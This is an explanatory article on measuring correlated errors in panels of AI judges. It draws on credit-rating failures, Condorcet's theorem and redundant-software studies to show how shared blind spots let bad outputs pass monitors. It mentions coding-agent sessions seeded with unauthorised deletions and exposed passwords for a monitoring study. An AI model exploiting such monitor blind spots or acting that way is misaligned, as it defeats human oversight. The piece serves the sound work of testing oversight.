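# Shared errors in panels of AI judges, and what failed credit ratings teach about measuring them

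## How a panel of AI judges resembles a rated pool of loans

An AI judge is an AI model that accepts, rejects or scores another model's output, such as an answer to a question, a summary of a contract, or the full record of a session by a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on its own). Developers use judges because current systems produce far more than people can read. Often they run several judges, called a panel, on the same output and combine the verdicts.

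A panel of AI judges deserves more trust than a single judge only so far as its members make different mistakes. If they all go wrong on the same outputs, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Credit rating agencies faced this problem in the years before 2008, when they rated securities built from pools of loans. The safety of those securities depended on how many loans would fail together, and many of the ratings turned out far too high. The agencies' methods and results are well documented, and are a useful comparison for the much newer evidence on AI judges.

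### Judges, panels and certificates

A judge works from a prompt that sets out what counts as a good output. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the judge rates a single output and relies on its own notion of quality for whatever the prompt leaves open. A developer can also supply a reference answer and ask whether the output contains it, or show the judge two outputs and ask which is better. Developers usually ask about each pair twice, with the order swapped, because the order can affect the verdict.

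The alternatives to an AI judge are a fixed program and a person. A program that compares strings or runs tests is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects good answers that come in an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard of quality and cost the most. AI judges, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls model-based graders, can handle open-ended work at scale, but their verdicts vary from run to run and developers have to calibrate them against people. Anthropic lists "multi-judge consensus" as an ordinary way to use them. An aggregation rule turns several verdicts into one. Anthropic describes two common ones for graders of any kind: every grader must pass the output, or a weighted total must reach a threshold.

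One reason to pool judges is that models tend to favour outputs from models by the same developer. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore used judges from three companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answer stays within the document it was given.

Another reason is that different judges have different biases. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models scored 2,904 records of coding sessions for the severity of a fault, from 1 to 10. Averaging the scores of different models beat averaging repeated runs of one model, and averaging two cheap models often beat using a single expensive one. Averaging repeated runs cancels the random part of a judge's error but leaves its bias, while averaging a harsh judge with a lenient one partly offsets the biases of both. However, the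 best trio was only slightly better than the best single judge, with a rank correlation with the reference scores of 0.92 compared with 0.90. Apollo also chose that trio on the same data it used to score it, which inflates the result.

The user of a panel wants a certificate that the outputs it passes are bad no more often than a given rate. The closest thing to this in public use is probably the top grade of AILuminate, an industry benchmark for chatbot safety. The benchmark uses prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal replies, and a group of models marks each reply as violating or not. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) liken this group to a jury in *AILUMINATE*. A chatbot earns the grade Excellent if at most 0.1% of its replies violate the standard. The official test now uses 12,000 hidden prompts per language, according to MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, so a chatbot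 can give about twelve violating replies and still be graded Excellent. The four lower grades only compare a chatbot with reference systems.

The grade depends on how well the panel catches bad replies. If the panel misses half of them and raises no false alarms, a chatbot with a measured rate of 0.1% bad replies has a true rate of 0.2%, which a buyer might tolerate. But if all the judges overlook one kind of dangerous reply, the chatbot can give that reply any number of times without affecting its grade.

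Ghosh and colleagues designed the panel to keep false acceptances (bad outputs that a judge or panel passes) rare, even though this causes many false alarms. They check the panel against human ratings of a small sample, but still found evaluator error to be the greatest source of uncertainty in the grades. They also keep the panel's membership and aggregation rule secret so that nobody can get a perfect score by using the panel as a filter. The secrecy is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring how much the judges' mistakes overlap.

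### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The mathematical case for pooling verdicts dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it in modern form. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right grows with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. With *p* = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and about 98% with 25. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near 70% as the group grows, safely above half.

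Votes are independent only if learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the probability that the next one is. Jurors who never speak to each other can easily violate this condition, because the same lying witness may have fooled them all. The encyclopedia entry lists other causes that voters can share, including concepts, methods, and heat and noise in the room. When one juror is wrong, it is more likely that something misleading was present, and so more likely that the others are wrong too.

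AI judges that run separately are in the position of those silent jurors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models share a developer or base architecture, or are individually accurate. A developer who picks the most accurate judges will therefore tend to pick judges that fail together. Apollo Research's data show correlated errors within some developers' model families. When its researchers subtracted each judge's score from the reference score, the differences correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

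Theorists have tried to preserve Condorcet's result by considering one set of circumstances at a time. Among trials with a lying witness, for example, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But each juror in those trials is probably wrong, and when *p* is below one half, adding jurors makes a correct majority less likely. Nine independent jurors who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only about 10% of the time. The equivalent for a panel of AI judges is a shared blind spot, a class of items that all the judges get wrong. Adding judges with the same blind spot would only make the panel more consistently wrong on those items.

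Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere had more practical concerns when they proposed panels of judges in April 2024. The usual judge was GPT-4, then among the largest models available. They replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On factual questions the panel took the verdict with the most votes, and on tasks scored from 1 to 5 it took the average. They measured agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel also led GPT-4 on two similar sets, by 0.906 to 0.841 and by 0.867 to 0.830, though Haiku alone did slightly better on the last, at 0.873. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4.

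Some of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions. When the researchers told it not to overthink the comparison, its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725. They also acknowledged that they had tried few panels and few kinds of task. For a certificate, the larger problem is that kappa averages over all items, so a panel can agree very well with people overall even if every member makes the few errors that remain.

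### Pools, tranches and ratings

A loan or bond defaults when the borrower fails to pay what is due. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a way to make safe securities out of loans or bonds that are individually risky. A bank places a pool of these loans in a separate legal entity, which sells securities in layers called tranches. The pool's losses fall first on the junior tranche and reach the senior tranche only after the tranches below it have nothing left.

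Rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade each tranche on the scale they use for ordinary company bonds, from AAA down. A rating expresses either how likely the security is to default or how much its holder should expect to lose. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, note that the ten best grades in Fitch's figures span yearly default rates of only 0.02% to 0.75%, so a small estimation error can move a security by several grades.

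Their simplest example has two bonds. Each promises $1, but has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches against the pool. The junior tranche defaults if either bond does, while the senior tranche defaults only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche defaults 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so it is one-tenth as likely to default as either bond. The junior tranche defaults 19% of the time. If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche defaults 10% of the time and is no safer than a single bond. An analyst who studied each bond separately could not tell the two cases apart, because the individual default rate is 10% in both.

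The same thing happens in larger pools. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting over five years and a recovery of half its value after default, and set the default correlation at 0.20. Each bond alone would be rated BB+, just below investment grade. Yet the senior tranche, which made up 88% of the capital and bore only losses beyond the first 12% of the pool, was rated AAA. When they doubled the default probability, its expected payoff barely changed, although its rating fell to A+. They also simulated a second CDO built from the middle tranches of forty such pools, and its tranches were far more fragile. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.60 cut the expected payoff of the second CDO's own middle tranche by a quarter. Many of the securities that Moody's and its rivals downgraded in 2007 and 2008 were repackaged in this way.

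### The same sum for two judges

To measure how far two judges' mistakes overlap, take a set of items for which the right verdict is known and write down 0 for each item a judge gets right and 1 for each it gets wrong. The error correlation, also called phi (φ), is the ordinary correlation between the two judges' columns of zeros and ones. If the judges err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and are both wrong on a share *p*₁₂ of the items, then

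φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The numerator is the excess of joint errors over what independence would produce. When both judges err at the same rate *p*, the formula becomes the one Coval and colleagues give for the default correlation of two identical bonds, and it rearranges to

*p*₁₂ = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two judges each pass 10% of bad outputs, and their errors on those outputs have a correlation of 0.3, both judges pass 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of the bad outputs. Out of 1,000 bad outputs, the first judge passes 100. The second judge catches 63 of those and passes the other 37. It would catch 90 if its errors were independent of the first judge's.

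The table gives the same calculation for other correlations. Its last column shows how reliable a certificate would be, assuming that one output in ten is bad and that both judges pass every good one.

| Error correlation | Bad outputs that both judges pass | First judge's misses that the second catches | Bad share of all outputs that both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% | 0.21% |
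| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 0.41% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 0.61% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 1.10% |

A developer who assumed the judges' errors were independent could comfortably certify a bad share of at most 0.2%. The true share is slightly above that limit at a correlation of 0.1 and twice the limit at 0.3, although each judge's own error rate is the same in every row.

A panel of AI judges resembles a CDO. Each judge is like a bond, and a judge's acceptance of a bad output is like a default. A panel that requires unanimity accepts a bad output only when every judge does, which is like a loss to the senior tranche. The certificate is like the rating.

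Other aggregation rules match other tranches. Coval and colleagues extend their example to three independent bonds and three tranches, which fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time. If three independent judges each pass 10% of bad outputs, the panel passes 0.1% of them when approval must be unanimous, 2.8% under majority vote, and 27.1% when a single approval is enough. Investors in a senior tranche accept a lower yield in return for more protection, and a developer who requires unanimity accepts that any one judge can reject a good output.

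Adding judges to a panel has the same limit as adding loans to a pool. Coval and colleagues point out that in a large pool, the bad luck of particular borrowers averages out, and the remaining losses come from whatever hits all the borrowers at once, such as a recession. Apollo Research likewise observes that averaging across judges cancels only independent errors, so a panel from one model family keeps that family's blind spots.

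### Where the comparison fails

A panel typically has three to nine members, while a pool may hold a hundred loans or more. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a larger panel of 32 judges on three language tasks and found that, counted by right and wrong answers, it was worth about two independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had found roughly the same for a panel of nine.

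Panels of judges are much smaller than pools of loans, which changes the calculations. In the simulated pool of 100 bonds, each default costs half a percent of the pool, so the senior tranche starts to lose money at the 25th default, when 75 bonds are still sound. A panel that must be unanimous fails only when every judge does. Credit models for large pools can treat the loans as more or less interchangeable, but in a panel of three the habits of each judge matter, and replacing one may change the result completely. Small panels are easier to measure directly. Nine judges can produce only 512 patterns of right and wrong answers, so with enough test items a developer can count how often the important patterns occur and rely less on a model. This counting is necessary with three or more judges, because the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail.

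Developers can also test judges whenever they like. For its study, Apollo Research planted faults, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, in real coding sessions and had all 16 models score the results. A rating agency could not create a recession to see which borrowers would stop paying, so it had to rely on past data. There was little of it for subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, because large-scale subprime lending had begun only recently. Anyone who certifies AI outputs therefore has an advantage over the agencies, though planted faults may differ from natural ones, and the most serious are hard to plant convincingly. Only 45 of Apollo's 2,904 sessions had the top severity score.

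Rating agencies' errors were easier to check than AI judges' errors, because loan defaults are recorded. Detecting a judge's error requires a trusted label, meaning a verdict on the same output that is reliable enough to count as the truth. For the data that trained AILuminate's evaluators, three human raters labelled each reply and the majority decided. Kohli's test items each had labels from 100 people. Apollo Research's reference scores came from a longer process in which several models were told about the planted fault and reviewed and corrected one another. The researchers agreed with the scores in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but they warn that this method is circular, because a judge does well by agreeing with other models.

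Wrong labels can make the measured overlap in judges' errors too low or too high. If the models that supply the labels share a blind spot with the judges, a bad output that they all miss is recorded as a good output that the judges correctly passed, so the shared error isn't counted. If a label is wrong for an unrelated reason, such as a tired annotator, judges who were all correct appear to have failed together.

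## Deciding which combination of errors would defeat the panel

Before collecting any labels, a developer needs to know which errors to count. A certificate fails when the panel passes too many bad outputs, and the aggregation rule determines how many judges must approve a bad output for it to pass. The same five judges can therefore form a strict panel or a lax one, depending on the rule.

### What each rule lets through

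For a panel of five to accept a bad output, all five judges must be wrong under unanimity, three under majority rule, and only one if a single acceptance is enough. But stricter rules also make good outputs easier to block. One mistaken rejection is enough under unanimity, while all five judges must be wrong if a single acceptance is enough. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described this trade-off for organisations that approve proposals. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends it to AI judges whose errors are correlated.

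Each rule therefore requires a different measurement. For unanimity, the developer needs the joint failure rate, which is the share of bad outputs that every judge passes. For a majority of five, the developer needs the share that any three or more judges pass, and for the most permissive rule, the share that at least one judge passes. False rejections also matter to the certificate, because when a panel rejects good outputs, bad ones make up a larger share of what it passes.

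### The latent false-acceptance rate

A judge's average error rate hides large differences between outputs. Suppose half of the bad outputs are crude and half are subtle, and each judge passes 10% of the crude ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Each judge then passes 30% of bad outputs overall. Even if two judges decide independently within each group, both pass 1% of the crude outputs and 25% of the subtle ones, which is 13% of all bad outputs. Multiplying their average error rates would give only 9%.

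The general version of this idea gives every bad output its own latent false-acceptance rate, written α, which is the chance that the output fools a judge. It is latent because nobody observes it directly. The model treats the judges as independent once α is fixed, so an output fools *k* judges with probability α to the power *k*. The share of bad outputs that fool all *k* judges is the average of that power:

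joint failure rate on bad outputs = E[α*ᵏ*]

If every bad output had the same α, this would equal the average rate to the power *k*, as under independence. Otherwise it is larger for any two or more judges. The error correlation between two judges on bad outputs measures how much α varies:

φ = Var(α) / [ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)]

where ᾱ is the average of α.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through a case in which judges pass 30% of bad outputs on average and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Han assumes that α, the chance that a given bad output fools a judge, follows a beta distribution, whose shape between 0 and 1 is set by two parameters, here *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 1.63. About 28% of bad outputs then fool a judge less than one time in ten. About 23% fool a judge more than half the time, and 1.5% do so more than nine times in ten.

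The joint failure rate for five judges is the product of (*a* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*) for *j* from 0 to 4, which is 4.9%. The same distribution gives the pass rate for every other rule.

| Acceptances needed, out of five | Bad outputs passed if errors are independent | Bad outputs passed at correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five (unanimity) | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| Four | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Three (majority) | 16.3% | 25.6% |
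| Two | 47% | 42% |
| One (any acceptance) | 83% | 64% |

Correlation multiplies the failure rate of unanimity by 20 and that of majority rule by about 1.6, but it lowers the failure rate of the most permissive rule. Each column averages 30%, the rate for a single judge. Li and Hai prove that this average holds at any correlation. It holds because an output that fools three judges, for example, passes under exactly three of the five rules. Correlation therefore cannot make every rule worse. It moves all the failure rates towards 30%, and unanimity's rises by the largest factor because it was furthest below 30% when errors were independent. The senior tranche of a CDO is in the same position, as the two-bond example showed.

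Requiring unanimity still passes the fewest bad outputs in either column, but a developer who assumes the judges err independently will understate how many get through. If one output in ten is bad and the judges pass every good one, that developer would certify that 0.03% of the passed outputs are bad, when the true share is 0.54%.

These figures depend on the beta distribution, which is convenient but has little direct evidence behind it. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses it for three language models that issue trading signals. The paper proves that, under this distribution, the accuracy of a majority vote of three falls steadily as correlation rises, from Condorcet's value for independent votes to the accuracy of a single model. It presents this result as showing the direction of the effect and does not test the assumptions.

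### Why later checks catch less

Developers often run a unanimous panel as a series of checks, where each judge sees only the outputs the previous one accepted. According to Hidayet Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026), if the checks are independent, each one multiplies the odds that a surviving output is good by the same factor, so a few checks of modest quality produce very high reliability.

Han shows how correlation undermines this. In his example, the first check passes 30% of bad outputs. The second check receives only the bad outputs that the first passed. These are disproportionately the ones that judges in general miss, so it passes 51% of them. The third passes 62% of those that reach it, the fifth 74% and the tenth 86%. The tenth judge is as good as the first, but the earlier checks have already caught the easy errors.

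If half of the original outputs are bad and the judges never reject a good one, 4.7% of the outputs that pass five checks are bad. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would be 0.24%, about a twentieth of that. After ten checks the true figure is 1.8%, about 3,000 times what it would be with independent errors. More checks keep reducing the misses, but slowly. Going from ten checks to twenty cuts the share of bad outputs that pass from 1.8% to 0.6%, while with independent errors it would fall from six in a million to almost zero.

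A shared blind spot limits how far extra checks can reduce a panel's errors. If 10% of bad outputs fool every judge every time, the panel passes at least that 10% however many checks it runs. When half of the original outputs are bad, at least 9% of what the panel passes is bad too. Only a judge without the blind spot can lower that figure. The size of a blind spot is hard to estimate because, in a small sample of verdicts, outputs that fool judges 97% of the time look almost the same as outputs that always fool them.

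The examples so far assume that judges accept every good output. Han also considers judges who accept 67% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones on average, with both rates varying from output to output. If half the outputs are good to begin with, 69% of those that pass one check are good. That share peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. If the judges' errors were independent, it would be 98% after five checks and nearly 100% after twenty.

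The decline depends on which outputs pass the earlier checks. In this example, a small group of bad outputs fools nearly every judge, while few good outputs are so plainly good that nearly every judge accepts them. By the sixth check, the judge accepts 78% of the remaining bad outputs and 76% of the remaining good ones, so the check slightly raises the share of bad outputs among those accepted, and later checks raise it more. The panel also becomes very wasteful, since only 18% of good outputs survive five checks and 1% survive twenty.

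Han tested the method on 4,000 synthetic outputs with known values of α. Fitted to eight verdicts on each output, the model predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, against a true value of 95.3%. This confirms that the method works when outputs behave as the model assumes, but not that real judges behave this way or that the reliability of real panels peaks at five checks. A single α per output also describes one judge run repeatedly, or closely related judges, better than it describes judges from different developers, for which different outputs may be difficult.

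Li and Hai do have real verdicts, with 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks. The models judged short programs, worked solutions to maths problems, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and claims to be checked against evidence. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, then used them to predict how panels of three to nine would do on the other half, under every possible threshold. Predictions that assumed independent errors accounted for 84% of the variation in results. Allowing one common cause of error raised this to 91%, and allowing a separate correlation for each pair of judges raised it to 97%. Li and Hai used a different distribution from Han's, so their results support the general idea of shared difficulty more than his particular curve.

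### Why a larger majority may not help

A majority-rule panel usually fails on outputs that fool each judge more often than not. *Odds Law* includes a theorem that as a panel grows, its majority error approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each judge more likely to be wrong than right. In Han's example, these cases are the bad outputs with α above one half, about 23% of all bad outputs. A single judge passes 30% of bad outputs, a majority of three passes 26.8%, and a majority of five passes 25.6%. Adding more judges never brings the figure below about 23%, whereas it would fall towards zero if the judges' errors were independent.

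A developer who knows only the average error rate and the correlation can't tell where this limit lies. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the systems through which AI agents hire and pay one another, proves that for some panels the majority error is at least the correlation times the error rate, whatever the panel's size. In these panels, the judges all copy one shared verdict with probability equal to the correlation, and that verdict is wrong as often as any single judge. The rest of the time they vote independently. If each judge passes 10% of bad outputs and the correlation is 0.3, the whole panel passes at least 3% of them, even with a thousand members.

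A panel can have the same error rate and correlation without having this floor. Suppose 27% of bad outputs each fool any given judge 37% of the time, independently, and the remaining 73% fool nobody. The average error rate is again 10% and the correlation is again 0.3, but no output has more than a 37% chance of fooling a judge, so a large enough panel voting by majority catches nearly all of them. The 3% floor is therefore the lowest error rate anyone can certify from the average error rate and correlation alone. To promise a lower rate, the developer needs evidence about how often the judges go wrong as a group.

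In a small test on real models, Sun and colleagues found that larger panels gave steadier results but did not catch more substandard replies. Eight models scored 120 replies that people had already rated for helpfulness, including 72 rated below the required standard. Individual models approved between 19 and 67 of those 72. Majority votes by panels of seven approved between 42 and 50, but the median stayed at 44 to 45 for every odd panel size. The typical judge was wrong about most of the substandard replies, so Condorcet's theorem gave no reason to expect improvement. The panels of seven also overlapped heavily because they were drawn from only eight models.

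Adding judges had mixed results in Li and Hai's larger set of votes. When they expanded random panels from 3 models to 25, a loss that counts both kinds of error fell from 0.245 to 0.194 for fact checking, and by similar amounts for code and truthfulness. It rose from 0.895 to 0.921 for maths, where many of the smaller models did little better than chance. They also calculated that if each judge were right 80% of the time, the majority vote of an unlimited panel would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single judge, given correlations in the range they measured between models from different families. Credit analysts know this formula as the Vasicek limit, which describes losses in a very large pool of similar loans.

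### Choosing a rule when errors have different costs

Requiring unanimity isn't always the best rule, even for someone who fears false acceptances. To set the number of acceptances required, Li and Hai multiply the odds that an output is bad by the harm of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. If one output in ten is bad and a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the two considerations cancel and the result is 1. With a higher result, more judges must accept, as in a safety review. With a lower one, fewer must, as when sorting through ideas that someone will examine again.

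When judges' errors are correlated, more approvals can be weaker evidence of quality. Suppose nine judges each accept 75% of good outputs, independently of one another, and all accept the same 25% of bad outputs. All nine approve 7.5% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones, so unanimous approval makes an output more likely to be bad. Exactly eight approve 23% of good outputs and no bad ones. This example is extreme, but Li and Hai show that a milder version arises in their model when judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad outputs than on good ones. Approval by all nine can then be weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight. A developer should therefore measure the correlation separately for good and bad outputs.

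How much this matters depends on the purpose. On Li and Hai's held-out items, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 across a range of penalties for errors (lower is better). Choosing the threshold to suit the penalties, while still assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Adding the measured correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss only slightly further, to 50.77. A developer who only wants a sensible rule might therefore lose little by ignoring correlation. Correlation matters more for a certificate, which states a rate, because an error in the correlation can make that rate wrong by a factor of 20.

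### What redundant software had already shown

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and acts on the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where spare components wear out at different times. The method's promised reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

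*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a 1985 NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee, showed why they generally would not. For each possible input, Eckhardt and Lee considered the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it, which corresponds to α for AI judges. Programs chosen at random fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically every input. They compared the situation to tossing two similar coins under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under the first condition and a 60% chance under the second. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. This happens even though neither coin affects the other, and programs can likewise fail together without any contact between their programmers. *The Effect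 of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper, calls this work the "first major breakthrough" in modelling diverse software and describes its key idea as variation in the difficulty of inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on real programs, so they tried out hypothetical distributions. In one, 99% of inputs caused no failures, the hardest inputs made 10% of programs fail, and the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas it would have fallen by a factor of more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently. Getting the rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five under independence. In another distribution, a few inputs made at least half of all programs fail, and no number of programs could bring the failure rate below five in a million.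 In a third, seven programs worked best, and larger groups did slightly worse. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture these effects.

The following year, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the experiment they had lacked. Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All worked in Pascal from the same specification, which an earlier study had helped clear of ambiguities. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment, which ran it on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference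 program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, gave correct results on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on the reported test statistic, independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They cautioned that they had studied a single, fairly small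 application, and concluded only that redundancy might improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicted.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It combined five coding agents with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

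Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average majority of three failed 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst program failed 10,469 tests and the worst trio 419. But the trios that failed at all failed about 416 tests on average, almost as many as the worst trio. Voting had removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made and left a single block of errors, probably the misdrawn circle, that two members of a trio shared.

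## Collecting labelled errors, and how many are needed

Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because all 27 programs ran on the same million inputs and a reference program supplied the right answers. To do the same for a panel of AI judges, a developer needs a table with a row for each output, a column for each judge's verdict and a column for the trusted label. Every judge must see the same outputs, because testing the judges on separate samples gives each one's error rate but can't show whether their mistakes coincide.

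### Which errors to collect

The bad outputs in the record should come from the system that the panel will check, because a judge may catch one source's errors and miss another's. Han cites a study by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own answers but caught the same errors when they came from outside. Testing those models only on outside errors would have made them look like good checkers.

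Invented errors have a different weakness, which is that somebody had to think of them. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audits a system that answers questions from databases. In the paper's illustrative case, a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query runs without an error message and the arithmetic is correct. An engineer who plants faults is more likely to name a table that doesn't exist or join the wrong columns, and an automatic check can catch both. Planted faults are still useful for dangers too rare to wait for, but they should be counted separately.

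The record also goes out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of models trained against automatic checkers, concludes that a checker's errors change as the model being trained improves, and recommends measuring the checker on that model's own outputs. Han adds that stronger models tend to make errors that are harder to detect. So after an upgrade, the old version's errors also count as borrowed.

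### Getting the labels right

A fixed rule can label answers with little effort, but some of the labels may be wrong. In Venkat and Anjali's audit, a benchmark's own rule marked 54.2% of the answers correct. It required results identical to a reference, so it rejected right answers that gave a name instead of an identifier, or 0.83 instead of 83%. Some of the reference queries were also wrong. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, grade each answer against the reference. Two people working independently agreed with its labels on all ten answers they checked.

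Label errors matter most when joint failures are rare. If ten of 1,000 outputs labelled bad are actually good and every judge accepts them, the measured joint failure rate will be at least 1%, even for a perfect panel. The developer can correct this with little work by re-examining the few outputs that were labelled bad but accepted by all the judges. Bad outputs that both the annotators and the judges missed are harder to find, because someone has to recheck a random sample of the outputs that everyone accepted.

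### How the format changes the answer

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group answers the same question wrongly. The models were answering questions rather than judging outputs, but joint failures are counted the same way. One experiment used 79 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. When the models chose from listed options, they almost never all failed the same question. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all 18 models failed the same ten questions, or 12.7%. Average accuracy changed much less sharply, falling from 66% to 51% among the models that took both versions.

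Luck explains much of the difference. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. If 18 models guessed this way independently, they would all miss the same question only about 0.6% of the time. Multiple-choice results therefore undercount the questions that no model can answer without seeing the options.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Only 11 models took both versions, so the change of models may account for part of the result. Five AI judges graded the written answers by majority vote, and the joint failure rate depends heavily on that rule. The rate is 24.1% if an answer counts as correct only when all five judges accept it, and 3.8% if one acceptance is enough. Even the lower rate is above the multiple-choice result.

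Chen also left out 51 of the original 130 questions because at least one model refused or ran out of space before answering. The models that did answer these questions performed far worse on them than on the rest, so leaving them out probably lowered the measured rate. A developer testing judges should keep such cases and treat a missing verdict as the panel would in use.

The test format matters for judges in the same way. If a test shows a judge one good and one bad output and asks which is better, a judge that guesses will be right half the time. The judge can also compare the two outputs, which it can't do if its real job is to find a fault in a single output. The test should use the same prompt, supporting material and kind of verdict as the working panel.

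### How many bad outputs to label

If the panel's joint failure rate on bad outputs is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint failure among *n* independent bad outputs is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a developer sees no joint failure in *n* bad outputs, the 95% upper bound on the joint failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 bad outputs, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 2,995. If 5% of the system's outputs are bad, finding that many means labelling about 6,000 or 60,000 outputs respectively. A small check of the labels also establishes little, since ten correct labels out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% at the same confidence level.

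When joint failures do occur, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, or exact interval. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which that number or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For Chen's ten failures in 79, the interval runs from 6.2% to 22.0%. It is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of the common bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when there are few failures and gives an interval of zero width when there are none.

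A certificate requires only the upper end of the confidence interval, so the whole 5% error probability can go on that side. Each joint failure observed raises the number of bad outputs required.

| Joint failures seen | Bad outputs needed for a bound below 1% | Outputs to label if 5% are bad | Bad outputs needed for a bound below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5,980 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 9,460 | 4,742 |
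| 2 | 628 | 12,560 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 15,460 | 7,752 |

The developer should choose a row before starting, because adding outputs until the bound looks good enough lowers the confidence below 95%. The smallest test, which allows no failures in 299 bad outputs, is hard to pass. A panel with a true joint failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing it, and about a 46% chance of passing the test that allows three failures in 773.

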